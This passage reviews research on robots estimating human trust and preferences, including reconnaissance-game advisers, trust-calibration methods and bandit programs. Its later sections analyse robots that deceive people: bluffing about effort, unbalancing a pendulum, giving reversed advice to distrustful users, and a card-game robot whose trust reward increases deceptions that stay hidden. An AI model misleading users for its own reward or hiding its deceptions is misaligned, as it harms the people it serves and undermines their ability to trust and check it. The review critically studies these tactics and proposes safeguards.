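| Voice, most likely target only | 12% | 16% |
| Voice, likely candidates with confidence | 0% | 8% |
| Assistance without a display | 8% | 4% |
| No assistance | 4% | 8% |

Many people liked seeing the robot's confidence in each object on the tidy shelving task, but on the cluttered table the extra boxes got in the way, and one participant "did not even look at the labels or the numbers". Long spoken updates were unpopular in both tasks because people had to listen while steering, and the robot's guess could change before the update finished. A few people liked the short spoken updates, which let them keep their eyes on the arm.

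Trust rose less consistently than performance. In the sorting task, adding the single box on the screen raised the average trust rating from 4.56 with assistance alone to 5.52 out of 7. No other display changed trust significantly in either task after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. As in the bottle experiment, they measured trust with a questionnaire afterwards, so the answers had no effect on how much the robot helped.

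The study can't show whether the extra trust was well calibrated. Some of it was probably deserved, because the robot inferred the target more accurately when people could see its guess. A better test would include trials in which the robot displays the wrong target with high confidence, and would check whether people take back control in time.

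## Estimating trust and preferences together in a reconnaissance task

The table-clearing planner took people's preferences as given and estimated their trust. The robots that learned from questions, pushes and joysticks estimated preferences but not trust. In *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming*, Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2023) built a system that estimates both and uses its trust estimate to determine how much a person's choices reveal about what they want.

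The task is a computer game in which a soldier searches 40 sites for gunmen. Before each search, a drone scans the site and reports the probability of a threat. A separate program, the adviser, then recommends either using an armoured robot for protection or going in without it, and the player decides. The soldier loses 5 points of health when meeting a gunman without the robot, but deploying the robot takes about 15 seconds. The researchers told players to protect the soldier and finish quickly but let them decide how to balance the two, so the best advice depends on the player.

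### Two reasons to accept advice

The adviser describes a player's preferences with a safety weight between 0 and 1, and the rest of the weight goes on saving time. It describes trust with the Beta model from the drone study. The two come together in a formula for whether the player will accept a recommendation:

P(accept) = trust + (1 − trust) × P(player would choose that action anyway)

Trust is the probability that the player simply does what the adviser recommends. Otherwise the player decides alone, following the noisy-choice model, and may still choose the recommended action. A refusal therefore has probability (1 − trust) × P(player would choose the other action).

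*Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) tested an earlier version on 45 people. That version assumed that players who did not follow the advice did the opposite. Under this assumption, an adviser can benefit from provoking players into doing the opposite of what it recommends, so the researchers had to add a reward for gaining trust. The new formula removes this incentive as long as the adviser and the player want the same thing.

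Suppose the drone reports a threat probability of 0.7, a player loses 10 points before weighting for either an injury or a delay, and the rationality coefficient is 1. A careful player with a safety weight of 0.8 loses 0.2 × 10 = 2 points by using the armoured robot and 0.8 × 0.7 × 10 = 5.6 points on average by going in without it. A hurried player with a safety weight of 0.3 loses 7 points with the robot and 2.1 on average without it. Deciding alone, the careful player would choose the armoured robot with probability 0.97, and the hurried player would choose it with probability 0.007.

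If the adviser recommends the armoured robot, the player's response favours one type over the other by these odds:

| Trust | Careful player accepts | Hurried player accepts | Odds after acceptance | Odds after refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.997 | 0.901 | 1.1 to 1 for careful | 37 to 1 for hurried |
| 0.2 | 0.979 | 0.206 | 4.8 to 1 for careful | 37 to 1 for hurried |
| 0 | 0.973 | 0.007 | 132 to 1 for careful | 37 to 1 for hurried |

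When trust is high, both types nearly always accept, so the adviser learns little about a person's preferences from an acceptance. If the adviser initially considers the two types equally likely, an acceptance raises its estimated probability that the person is the careful type to only 0.53 when trust is 0.9, but to 0.83 when trust is 0.2.

A refusal is equally informative about a person's type at every level of trust below 1. In this model, trust only leads to acceptance, so anyone who refuses must have been deciding for themselves. The chance of refusal for both types therefore includes the same factor, (1 − trust), which cancels when the adviser compares them.

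The real adviser considers every safety weight from 0 to 1 instead of just two. It updates its belief by Bayes' rule after each choice and uses the average of that belief as its estimate.

After each site, players rate their trust on a slider, and the adviser uses the ratings to fit the Beta model. It also counts its advice as a success if the recommended action turned out at least as well for that player as the alternative would have, and as a failure otherwise. The adviser estimates trust from these ratings and outcomes and learns preferences from the player's choices, so it never has to infer both from a single, ambiguous press of the stop button.

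### When the trust estimate is wrong

Overestimating trust makes the adviser slow to learn a player's preferences. Suppose a careful player has trust of 0.2, but the adviser estimates it at 0.9. Two acceptances should be enough to favour the careful type by more than 20 to 1, but the adviser would need 30 to reach those odds, which is most of a mission.

Underestimating trust is worse, because the adviser can become certain of something false. Suppose a hurried player has trust of 0.9, but the adviser estimates it at 0.2. The player accepts the armoured robot 90 per cent of the time, mostly out of trust, but the adviser treats each acceptance as fairly strong evidence that the player is careful. Five acceptances in a row, which will happen 59 per cent of the time, bring the adviser's odds that the player is careful rather than hurried to about 2,400 to 1. With the right trust estimate, the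 odds would be 1.7 to 1.

More evidence doesn't fix this. The player refuses about one time in ten, and one refusal that favors the right type by 37 to 1 can't outweigh nine acceptances that each favor the wrong type by 4.8 to 1. If every site were like this one, the adviser would settle on the right type only if its trust estimate stayed above about 0.66.

In the 2022 study, the trust model's typical error was 0.127 on a scale from 0 to 1. An underestimate of that size would slow learning in this example but not reverse it. Players in the later experiments also rated their trust after every site, which should have kept large errors rare, but an adviser in real use would be unlikely to get a rating after every decision.

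Errors in the two estimates can also make each other worse. With equal costs, a player with a safety weight of 0.3 is worse off using the armoured robot even when a gunman is there, because the delay matters more to them than the injury. An adviser that wrongly classes this player as careful will count its advice as a success whenever a gunman appears. Between ratings, it will predict rising trust while the player's trust is falling. It will then learn even less from the player's acceptances, although refusals will still correct it.

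The evidence from refusals depends heavily on the rationality coefficient, though not on trust. Halving the coefficient to 0.5 cuts the odds after a refusal from 37 to 1 to 6.5 to 1, because a careful player would then refuse by mistake more often. In simulations by Asmar and Kochenderfer, where an agent collected rocks with help from an adviser, the agent did worse with advice than without it when it assumed the wrong coefficient. The adviser's coefficient was 1. The agent averaged 23.6 points when it knew this, 15.0 when it assumed 5, and 21.6 with no advice.

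### What the simulations predicted

Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024) first tested the adviser on simulated players in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*. The way these players' trust changed was fitted to data from the people in the 2022 study. The researchers varied how much weight the player and the adviser each gave to safety, and compared a town where 30 per cent of sites held a threat with one where 70 per cent did.

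A mismatch in weights lowered trust a lot in the dangerous town, but much less in the safe one. This is at least partly because the threat probabilities the drone reported tended to be near 0.1 for empty sites and 0.9 for dangerous ones. At a probability of 0.1 with equal costs, using the armoured robot is worthwhile only for someone with a safety weight above 0.91. Nearly everyone therefore agrees about most sites in a safe town, so an adviser with the wrong weights still gives acceptable advice.

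The researchers then compared an adviser that adopted each player's estimated weight with one that kept a weight of 0.5. Players with a safety weight below 0.5 trusted both about equally. Players above 0.5 lost trust in the fixed adviser, especially in dangerous towns, but not in the adaptive one. An adviser with a weight of 0.5 and equal penalties for injury and delay will never recommend the armoured robot, because the delay is certain and the injury is not. Players who care more about time than health agree with that advice, while the rest come to think the adviser is reckless.

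Trust could also be low when the player's and adviser's weights matched, if both were extremely cautious. Suppose both have a safety weight of 0.95 and the threat probability is 0.1. Using the armoured robot loses 0.5 points, and going in without it loses 0.95 on average, so the adviser is right to recommend protection. But nine times out of ten there is no threat, and a player who judges advice by its outcome sees 15 wasted seconds. The researchers therefore suggest that an adviser might do better to move only partway towards a very cautious player's preferences.

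The simulated players followed the formula that the adviser assumed, so these results show what the model implies, and real players could behave differently.

### Two experiments with students

In *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*, Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024) report two experiments with students at the University of Michigan. Each student played three missions of 40 sites, with a different adviser each time and in varying order:

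- The *non-learner* assumed that the player's safety weight was the same as its own.
- The *non-adaptive learner* estimated the player's weight and used it to predict their trust and choices, but still gave advice that suited its own weight.
- The *adaptive learner* estimated the player's weight and adopted it.

The experiments used different priors. For the first, with 30 students, the researchers ran their learning method on the choices people had made in the 2022 study and averaged the results to get an *informed prior*, which leaned towards protecting the soldier. For the second, with 24 students, they used an *uninformed prior* that treated every safety weight as equally likely, so its average was 0.5.

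| Average result | Informed: non-learner | Informed: non-adaptive | Informed: adaptive | Uninformed: non-learner | Uninformed: non-adaptive | Uninformed: adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust over the mission (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Trust after the last site (0 to 1) | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| Choices that matched the advice (of 40) | 36.0 | 35.3 | 36.0 | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
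| Intention to rely on it (1 to 7) | 4.34 | 4.10 | 3.70 | 2.16 | 2.38 | 3.58 |
| Workload (lower is better) | 36.9 | 34.5 | 39.0 | 38.2 | 39.8 | 31.1 |
| Team performance | 61.5 | 60.3 | 55.8 | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

With the uninformed prior, players trusted the adaptive learner significantly more than the non-adaptive learner or the non-learner, agreed with it more often and were more willing to rely on it. Workload also differed significantly between the advisers. Players felt less frustrated and thought they had performed better with the adaptive learner. The non-adaptive learner did about as badly as the non-learner, so learning a player's preferences helped little unless the adviser acted on them.

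With the informed prior, the only significant difference was in the opposite direction. Players were less willing to rely on the adaptive learner than on the non-learner. The researchers suggest that even small adjustments may have made the adaptive learner seem less predictable. The difference could also be due to chance, since it was one significant result among many comparisons.

Team performance did not differ significantly in either experiment. The score combined the percentages of health and time left at the end, weighted by the preference the player stated before the mission. For example, a player who put a weight of 0.8 on health and finished with 70 per cent of the health and 40 per cent of the time would score 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 40 = 64. With the uninformed prior, players with the adaptive learner averaged 5.7 points more than those with the non-learner, about a third of a standard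 deviation. In a study of 24 people, a real improvement of that size could easily fail to reach significance. With the informed prior, players with the adaptive learner averaged 5.6 points less than those with the non-learner.

According to the University of Michigan's *Building trust between humans and robots when managing conflicting objectives* (2024), the study demonstrated that trust and team performance improve when the robot adapts. The experiments support the claim about trust in one of the two cases. On performance, they show only that players thought they were doing better.

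The 2023 report describes the same pattern with the uninformed prior among 12 engineering students. These students may be among the 24 in the later experiment, so the result may not be independent confirmation.

### A good default may be enough

The choice of prior seems to have mattered at least as much as adapting. Average trust in the non-learner was 0.73 with the informed prior and 0.42 with the uninformed one, a larger difference than adapting made. That 0.73 was also higher than the adaptive learner's 0.65 with the uninformed prior. These comparisons are rough because different students took part in each experiment, but they suggest that a sensible default for everyone worked at least as well as learning each player's preferences during the mission.

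The meaning of a weight of 0.5 depends on how the designer scales the costs. The simulations gave an injury and a delay equal costs, and on that scale, 0.5 means never using the armoured robot. The experiments' performance score implies a different trade-off. Players had 25 minutes, so one deployment used about 1 per cent of the time. One injury took 5 per cent of the soldier's health, assuming it started at 100 points. A player who weighted these percentages equally should have used the armoured robot whenever the threat probability was above 20 per cent. If the advisers in the experiments used the simulations' costs, the second experiment compared the adaptive learner with two alternatives that took rather large risks with the soldier's health.

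The informed prior worked well partly because the people were alike. It came from an earlier version of the same game with similar participants, and most players cared more about health than time. The researchers point out that a good default would be harder to find for a more varied population. They give a rehabilitation robot as an example of another use, where the robot has to balance a patient's pain against faster recovery. Patients probably differ more on that trade-off than students do on a soldier's health and time in a game, so adapting to each person could help more there.

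One person's preferences can also change during a task, for example when a player is running out of time. In *Effects of Learning State Dependence of Reward Weights on Trust*, Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2025) used data from an online study to let the weights depend on the situation. This improved trust and team performance in simulations, especially when missions covered a wider range of situations. The researchers present the work as a starting point for a study with people.

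### Did the adviser help, or just agree?

If an adviser learns what a player would do and then recommends it, the player will often agree, but the advice won't improve any decisions. Under the acceptance formula, a careful player in the earlier example would accept a recommendation of the armoured robot 97 per cent of the time even with no trust in the adviser, because they would have chosen that robot anyway.

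Bhat and colleagues explain their own results in much the same way. Players could usually decide for themselves from the drone's report, so they made similar choices with all three advisers. Only the adaptive learner's recommendations came to match those choices, and the researchers think this extra agreement lowered workload and raised trust.

On this account, the adviser helped by making the task easier and less frustrating, which is useful even if the decisions stay the same. But the experiments had no condition without an adviser, so we can't tell whether the adaptive learner reduced players' workload or the other two increased it by giving advice that players had to consider and reject.

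The higher trust could still be well calibrated. Lee and See define trust in terms of whether an agent will help someone achieve their goals, and an adviser is more likely to help if its advice reflects those goals. The adviser's value would be clearest when it had information the player lacked. In this game, it had advance information about roughly how common threats were, but the drone's report seems to have made that information nearly redundant.

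According to *What's the Difference?* (2026), a study of AI-assisted self-diagnosis, earlier experiments found that advice close to a person's first estimate makes them more confident even when it barely changes the estimate. Advice from AI similarly raised people's certainty more when it agreed with their initial judgement. An adaptive adviser could therefore make players more confident in a poor strategy.

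People don't always prefer an adviser that agrees with them, though. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) showed 121 people advice from three chatbots on everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for family. In 40 per cent of cases, people said they would consult the chatbot that appealed to their values but recommended the opposite of their decision. They chose the one that matched both their values and their decision in 31 per cent of cases, and the one that matched only their decision in 29 per cent.

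This preference disappeared when people considered using the same chatbots for new tasks, including writing messages or acting for them. People also became more reluctant to use any of the chatbots, rejecting all three in 38 per cent of choices about which could act on their behalf, compared with 12 per cent of choices about which to consult. People may welcome a second opinion more when they keep the final decision, as the players did, than when they hand it over.

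Park and colleagues inferred each person's own decision from a questionnaire about values instead of asking what they would do, so some of the advice labelled as opposing may have matched what the person wanted.

### Counting only the changed minds

Researchers could better test the reconnaissance adviser by asking players for a decision before showing them the advice, then looking only at the sites where the decision and the advice differed. Srinivasan and Thomason (2025), in *Adjust for Trust*, used this method with people answering science questions and doctors making diagnoses. Each person gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and gave a final answer. They then learned which answer was correct and rated their trust from 0 to 10.

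People who initially disagreed with the AI were more likely to switch to its answer when their trust was high. Doctors accepted 26 per cent of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8 per cent otherwise. They rejected 68 per cent of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40 per cent otherwise. The correlations between trust and switching were 0.80 to 0.95, but they were calculated from averages at each level of trust, which makes individual decisions look more predictable than they were.

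The researchers then adjusted the AI's behaviour to the user's trust. When trust was below 5, the AI gave reasons for its answer, which reduced wrongful rejections at those moments by 13 to 31 per cent. When trust was above 8, it gave reasons why it might be wrong, which reduced wrongful acceptances by 10 to 23 per cent. Giving reasons every time worked less well, and always giving supporting reasons made doctors less accurate. Such an adviser uses its trust estimate to make people think harder when they are most likely to misjudge its advice, whether or not it agrees with them.

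The method depended on people reporting their trust after every question. When Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from the interaction alone, they could not reliably identify moments of high or low trust. In *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, estimates based on behaviour did track people's own ratings. Whether trust can be inferred from behaviour matters for any system that estimates trust and preferences together, because without ratings it has to get most of its evidence about both from the same choices.

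### Learning when to follow advice

Another approach ignores what people feel and uses results to learn when advice is worth following. *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (Henrique and Santos, 2025) uses a *contextual bandit*, a program that picks an option based on the situation and learns from the resulting reward. Unlike an MDP, it assumes that its choice doesn't affect the next situation.

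Their program estimates the best answer from the facts of a case and the opinions of the person and the AI. It then marks each opinion that matches its estimate as one to trust, and the others as ones to doubt. The researchers measure miscalibration as the reward a team lost by not always making the best decision. By Lee and See's distinction, this measures reliance, since it depends only on what the team did.

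They tested the method on records from three earlier studies. In one, 21 doctors diagnosed growths in the bowel from videos. The doctors were right about 80 per cent of the time alone and 85 per cent with an AI's advice, while the AI alone was right 87 per cent of the time. The best of three bandit programs reached 96 per cent. This suggests that the doctors didn't make full use of the information in their own and the AI's opinions and confidence levels.

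The other two results are less convincing. In one, people and an AI predicted whether speed daters would want to meet again. The best program was right 94 to 96 per cent of the time, compared with about 64 per cent for the teams. But the AI was right exactly 70 per cent of the time in each of three groups, which suggests that participants saw a fixed set of cases. If so, the program may have learned the answers to those cases, which would not help it with new ones.

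In the third study, people rated the risk that a released defendant would break the terms of release. The score for each case was 100 minus the distance between the rating and the outcome, which counted as 0 if the defendant complied and 100 if not. On the largest set of cases, the best program scored exactly 744,700 out of 1,100,000 in all 100 runs, although the researchers shuffled the cases each time. The program probably rated every defendant at zero risk, which would produce the same score in every run. The scoring method rewards this. If 68 per cent of defendants comply, rating everyone at 0 earns an average of 68 points per case, while rating everyone at an accurate 32 per cent earns only 56. Such a program would beat the teams' 635,340 without learning anything about when to follow advice.

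A different program performed best on each dataset, and two of the three did worse than the human-AI teams on at least one dataset. The third did better than the teams on every dataset, though it was right on only 90 per cent of the bowel diagnoses. Someone setting up such a system would have to choose a program before knowing which one suited the task.

The method also needs a prompt and accurate reward after every decision. The reconnaissance game partly provides this, because players find out at once whether a gunman was there. But whether the advice was good also depends on the player's safety weight. A bandit would have to estimate that weight too, or it would learn when to follow advice that suits somebody else. Henrique and Santos have so far run their program only on past decisions. They leave to future studies the question of how people respond when they see its judgement before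 they choose.

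## Robots that gain by misleading people who trust them

The table-clearing robot that failed on purpose was trying to earn points for the whole team. But a robot whose goals differ from its user's can gain at the user's expense. In *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, Losey and Sadigh work out when this happens. In their model, the robot knows both its own goals and the person's, but the person has to infer the robot's goals from its actions.

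### The trusting person

Losey and Sadigh call a person *trusting* if they assume that the robot's actions are not meant to influence them. If the robot returns from the kitchen with one plate, a trusting person concludes that carrying two is hard for it. A fully *rational* person realises that the robot could predict this conclusion and bring only one plate to get help.

The assumption that a robot isn't bluffing is narrower than trust as Lee and See define it. Someone might doubt the robot's ability to grip an object without ever suspecting it of bluffing. In Lee and Moray's terms, the assumption concerns the robot's purpose.

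### One plate or two

Suppose a person and a robot have two rounds to set a table. Either can carry up to two plates per round, but they can't both carry in the same round. Each earns 1 point for every plate on the table at the end, whoever carried it, and loses points for their own effort:

points lost in a round = effort weight × (plates carried)²

With an effort weight of w, carrying one plate gains 1 − w points and carrying two gains 2 − 4w. Carrying two is better if w is below 1/3, and carrying one is better if w is between 1/3 and 1. The robot's weight is 0.2 and the person's is 0.25, so each would carry two plates per round if the other carried none.

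Losey and Sadigh assume that when the person knows the robot's weight, the robot carries the plates. It brings four and earns 4 − 0.2 × (4 + 4) = 2.4 points, and the person earns 4.

When the person doesn't know the weight, the robot can do better by bringing one plate in the first round. A trusting person infers that the weight is between 1/3 and 1 and that the robot therefore won't carry two plates, so the person brings two in the second round. The robot earns 3 − 0.2 = 2.8 points, and the person earns 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 2. Compared with when the person knows the weight, the robot gains 0.4 points, the person loses 2, and one fewer plate reaches the table.

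A rational person works out which robots would gain from this bluff. A robot scores 3 − w points by bluffing and 4 − 8w by carrying all four plates, so it gains from bluffing if w is above 1/7. A robot that brings one plate could therefore be a bluffer with w between 1/7 and 1/3 or an honest robot with w between 1/3 and 1. Which of these the person thinks more likely depends on their prior.

If every weight from 0 to 1.5 is equally likely, only 22 per cent of the robots that bring one plate are bluffing, so even a rational person will carry the other plates. But if most robots find carrying easy, with an average weight of about 0.1 and high weights exponentially rarer, about 85 per cent of the robots that bring one plate are bluffing. A rational person would not be convinced, so the robot does best to carry all four. A trusting person is fooled in both cases, because they never consider that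 a robot with a weight below 1/3 might bring one plate.

Suspicion therefore protects people only if they also know roughly what robots are like, which the owner of a new kind of robot may not. Assuming that the person trusts the robot turns the problem into an ordinary MDP whose state includes the person's belief about the robot. The planner then finds the bluff by maximising the robot's reward, without anyone having to program it.

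### When influence helps both sides

A robot's influence can also leave both the robot and the person better off. Losey and Sadigh simulated a person and a robot pushing a table towards a goal, each trying to get it there with little effort. In the robot's objective, the weight on its own effort averaged 5, but the simulated people initially believed it was about 0.1, so they expected the robot to do far more of the pushing than its objective favoured.

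A robot that planned for a trusting person began by pulling the table away from the goal. The person concluded that the robot cared a lot about its own effort, and took over. Both did better than when the robot acted as if the person already knew its goal, or as if it could make the person believe anything.

Losey and Sadigh describe this as misleading the person, but it differs from the plate bluff because the simulated people started with an estimate about fifty times too low. The robot's initial show of reluctance moved that estimate towards the truth. The tactic also depended on people drawing the expected conclusion from the robot's behaviour. When they learned nothing from it, the robot could do worse than both alternatives, because it had wasted effort pulling the table the wrong way.

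### Ten people and a pendulum

In the study with people, ten volunteers used a keyboard to move a cart and keep a simulated pendulum upright on it. A virtual robot also pushed the cart. One version of the robot always helped balance the pendulum, while the other unbalanced it at the start to get the person to take over. The researchers meant the second version's objective to reward the person's involvement as well as an upright pendulum. Each participant had five trials with each version.

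People controlled the cart for significantly more of the time with the robot that unbalanced the pendulum, but the pendulum spent significantly less time upright. They also rated several statements about the robots from 1 to 7:

| Average rating | Always helped | Unbalanced the pendulum |
|---|---|---|
| I understood what the robot wanted | 5.45 | 5.05 |
| It wanted to keep the pendulum upright | 5.60 | 3.45 |
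| I adapted to the robot | 3.75 | 5.10 |

The difference in the first row was not significant, so people felt about equally sure that they understood each robot. They were mostly wrong about the second robot, which did want the pendulum upright. But the second rating also drew on a statement that the robot's objective differed from the participant's, which was true of this robot because it valued the participant's involvement.

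The extra effort is weak evidence that the robot exploited anyone's trust. A falling pendulum needs more correction than a balanced one, so people would have pressed more keys whatever they believed about the robot's goal. A robot that stopped helping for a few seconds might have had the same effect.

### Is this good for rehabilitation?

Losey and Sadigh suggest such tactics could help prevent *over-assistance*, where a robot helps so much that people stop trying. This is a concern in therapy after a stroke, because patients need to practise moving for themselves. A robot that made a patient do more could serve the patient's goal of recovering, unlike the robot that left someone else to carry the plates.

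But the pendulum study measured involvement, not learning or recovery. Extra effort helps only if it is the right kind of practice, and a patient who keeps failing because the robot interferes may get discouraged. Patients who think the robot is working against them may also stop using it. A therapist can avoid these problems by setting the robot to help less and telling the patient why. The study would have to show that misleading people works better than this, but it didn't compare the two.

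The effect may also fade over months of therapy. In *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2022), an autonomous car tried to get human drivers to slow down. Thirty people drove alongside it repeatedly and got significantly further along the lane in their last encounter than in their first. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025) also found that existing methods worked for a few interactions, then failed as people adapted. These methods assume that people always respond to the same behaviour in the same way.

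### Giving the opposite advice

A robot may also gain by misleading people who distrust it, even if they share its goal. *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, by Guo, Shi and Yang, uses an earlier version of the reconnaissance task, in which the person can put on protective gear, instead of using an armoured robot, before entering each of 15 sites. With the researchers' weights for health and time, the team loses these points at each site:

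| | Person wears gear | Person goes without |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 61 | 110 |
| No threat | 50 | 6 |

In the *reverse psychology* model, people follow the robot's advice with a probability equal to their trust and otherwise do the opposite. Suppose trust is 0.2 and the robot is sure that a site is safe, where going without gear loses 6 points and wearing it loses 50. If the robot honestly recommends going without gear, the person does so 20 per cent of the time, and the average loss is 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 50 = 41.2 points. If it recommends wearing gear, the person goes without it 80 per cent of the time, and the average loss is 14.8 points.

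The person then finds no threat and concludes that the robot was wrong. They trust the robot less as a result, which makes its next piece of reversed advice more effective.

Honest advice at a trust of 0.8 also loses 14.8 points on average, so under this model the robot does equally well at a trust of 0.2 or 0.8. It does worst at 0.5, when the person is equally likely to choose either action. From there, a failure lowers trust more than a success raises it, because the researchers set the failure gain at 20 and the success gain at 10. If a and b in the Beta model are both 100, one failure lowers trust to 0.45, while one success raises it only to 0.52. An adviser that maximises the mission score will therefore sometimes push a neutral person towards distrust.

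In the researchers' other model, called *disuse*, people who don't follow the advice decide for themselves, as in the later reconnaissance experiments. The simulated adviser then gained nothing by reversing its advice, and it stayed honest.

Choosing the wrong model lowers the mission score. The table gives average mission scores over 10,000 simulated runs in which trust started at 0.33 and the robot was good at detecting threats. Scores closer to zero are better.

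| What the adviser assumes | People do the opposite | People decide for themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Distrustful people do the opposite | −768 | −809 |
| Distrustful people decide for themselves | −878 | −711 |
| They do the opposite, but trust earns a bonus | −833 | −763 |

An adviser that assumes people will do the opposite of what it recommends gains 110 points if they do and loses 98 if they don't. If it cannot tell who is contrary, it gains points on average only when at least 47 per cent of people are.

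### Rewarding trust

Guo, Shi and Yang's remedy is the bonus in the last row, which gives the adviser extra points whenever its recommendation matches what the person finds at the site. Such a match raises the person's trust. The bonus is about 30 points at the first site, 6 at the fifth and almost nothing at the last.

Suppose trust is 0.4 and the first site is safe. Reversed advice would save an average of 8.8 points, but honest advice earns the 30-point bonus, so honesty is better there. At the last site, the bonus is too small to matter, so the adviser will still mislead someone who distrusts it.

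When trust started at 0.67, the bonus barely changed the mission score, from −798 to −801. When trust started at 0.33 and people were contrary, it lowered the score by 65 points. Final trust averaged 0.35 with the bonus and 0.22 without it, so the bonus mainly kept the adviser from lowering trust.

If the bonus is too large, the robot may sacrifice the mission to gain trust. Guo, Yang and Shi (2023), in *Reward Shaping for Building Trustworthy Robots in Sequential Human-Robot Interaction*, show how to limit this loss. They give each state of trust a score, called a *potential*, and pay the robot for changes in it:

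bonus = discount × new potential − old potential

If later rewards are not discounted, the bonuses over a whole mission add up to the final potential minus the starting potential, because the potentials in between cancel. If the possible final potentials differ by at most 30 points, the robot can gain at most 30 points by choosing a plan that leaves it more trusted, so it will never give up more than 30 points of mission reward to do so. In simulations, raising this limit made the robot honest at more levels of trust. The researchers note that the same method could reward a robot for moving trust towards a chosen level instead of always raising it, which would suit calibration better.

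These methods limit what the robot gives up for trust, but they don't require it to be honest. In *ToP-ToM*, Yu, Serhan and Cangelosi (2023) simulated a card game in which an opponent may lie about the cards they discard. A robot that knows the truth advises its teammate whether to challenge. The teammate's trust changes only after a challenge, which turns the cards face up.

The table counts the times the robot successfully used reversed advice on a distrustful teammate:

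| Robot's reward | Opponent was lying | Opponent was truthful |
|---|---|---|
| Winning only | 3,484 | 454 |
| Winning, plus a reward for trust | 1,338 | 1,547 |
| Winning, plus a reward for trust that varies with the teammate's trust | 192 | 1,468 |

The teammate could discover a deception when the robot advised against challenging a lying opponent and the teammate challenged anyway, because the cards then showed that the advice was wrong. When the robot recommended challenging a truthful opponent and the teammate refused, the cards stayed face down and the deception stayed hidden. Both rewards for trust reduced the discoverable deceptions and more than tripled the hidden ones.

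The researchers present the varying reward as a good balance between trust and performance. But a robot rewarded for being trusted is partly rewarded for not getting caught when it misleads people. Distrustful teammates also made the right decision only 42 per cent of the time with the varying reward, compared with 53 per cent when the robot gave random advice.

### Do distrustful people really do the opposite?

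All of these results come from simulated people. The 2022 reconnaissance experiment used the reverse psychology model with real players, but it could not show whether the model was right, because with only two options, someone who ignores the advice and someone who deliberately defies it can make the same choice. Bhat and colleagues recommended trying other models of behaviour.

A later experiment by Bhat and colleagues gives indirect evidence against the reverse psychology model. Players made similar choices with all three advisers, including the two they trusted less. If they had been doing the opposite of what they were told, their choices would have changed when the advice changed. But these players also had the drone's report to guide them, and people who have only the advice might behave differently.

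An adviser that reverses its advice would therefore rely on a response that did not appear in these experiments. If people don't respond that way, it gives bad advice to those who already distrust it.

### When is influence acceptable?

Guo, Shi and Yang object to reversed advice mainly because it could eventually lead people to stop using the robot. That reason doesn't apply if nobody finds out about the reversal, as often happened in the card game.

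In *Responsible Personalisation*, Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues (2026) define manipulation as exploiting how people think or feel to steer them in ways that mainly serve the system or its designers, rather than what the person would want on reflection. They argue that influence can be acceptable if it serves the user's own goals, is transparent, and leaves the user free to refuse.

The plate bluff fails the first condition because it leaves the person worse off. Unbalancing a patient's exercise might meet that condition but would fail on transparency if the patient didn't know about it. Reversed advice could serve a contrary user's goals, but the robot can hardly disclose the tactic, because it works only while the user believes the advice is sincere.

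One practical test is whether the influence would still work if the robot explained it. Encouragement and harder exercises usually would, but a false show of reluctance would not. A patient could agree in advance that the robot will sometimes make an exercise harder without warning. This would be more transparent than keeping it secret, but it may also weaken the effect.

Andriella and colleagues warn that even a robot meant to help people becomes paternalistic if it repeatedly puts its estimate of what they need above what they say they want. Their example is someone with diabetes who wants to eat a lot of ice lollies. They recommend that designers work with users, ethicists and experts in the field to decide how a robot should handle such conflicts before it faces them.

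### The risks of personalised help

Personalisation carries some of the same risks even when nobody intends to mislead. A robot that learns to anticipate someone's needs may do things the person could do alone, and the person may gradually lose skill and confidence. Andriella and colleagues say help is justified when it makes people more able to act, but becomes a problem when it replaces their judgement or action. This supports Losey and Sadigh's worry about over-assistance, but it does not support their remedy.

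A robot's mistaken beliefs about its user can also reinforce themselves. If it wrongly concludes that someone finds an exercise too hard, it will offer easier ones, so the person never gets a chance to show that they can manage the harder one. The robot becomes more confident as its predictions come true. An adviser that learns to mirror what a user already prefers can similarly fail to correct its mistakes.

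Standard measures of success may hide these problems. Engagement and compliance rise when a robot manipulates people effectively, and the pendulum study counted greater involvement as a success. Andriella and colleagues therefore want researchers to measure independence, confidence and retained skills over time.

Privacy is also a concern, because people may agree to let a robot record their movements without realising what it can infer from them, such as how much they trust it. The robot can use this estimate to correct overtrust, but also to work out when the person would believe a bluff.

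The review draws on published research and workshop debates among sixteen experts, and it doesn't measure how often these harms occur. It reports mixed evidence on whether people trust a physical robot more than a virtual one, and little direct evidence that robots lead people to treat one another, or themselves, as less than human.

### Safeguards

Andriella and colleagues recommend first asking whether a robot needs to personalise its help at all. If it does, they suggest restricting emotional appeals and persuasive guidance unless the user or another responsible person explicitly allows them. Users should be able to see what the robot has inferred about them, ask why it did something, and override it. The robot should occasionally test its assumptions, for example by offering a harder exercise, but gradually with people who find surprises distressing.

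They illustrate this with an imagined robot that gives memory exercises to older adults with mild cognitive impairment. It adapts only the difficulty, the reminders and the kind of encouragement. It explains its recommendations, and users can choose a different exercise or turn off the adaptation. Therapists regularly check its model of each user, and developers, clinicians and caregivers agree in advance who is responsible for what.

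These measures would make the pendulum tactic hard to use in secret, but most of them depend on the robot's explanations being true. A robot that earns reward for keeping people involved could also learn to give whichever explanation keeps them involved, true or not. Therapists would need logs of both what the robot estimated and what it told the user, so they could compare the two. Designers could go further with a robot that gives advice, and require it to recommend whatever it estimates is best for the user. In Guo, Shi and Yang's simulations, honest advice lost 110 points with distrustful people who did the opposite, but it was the best policy with people who thought for themselves.
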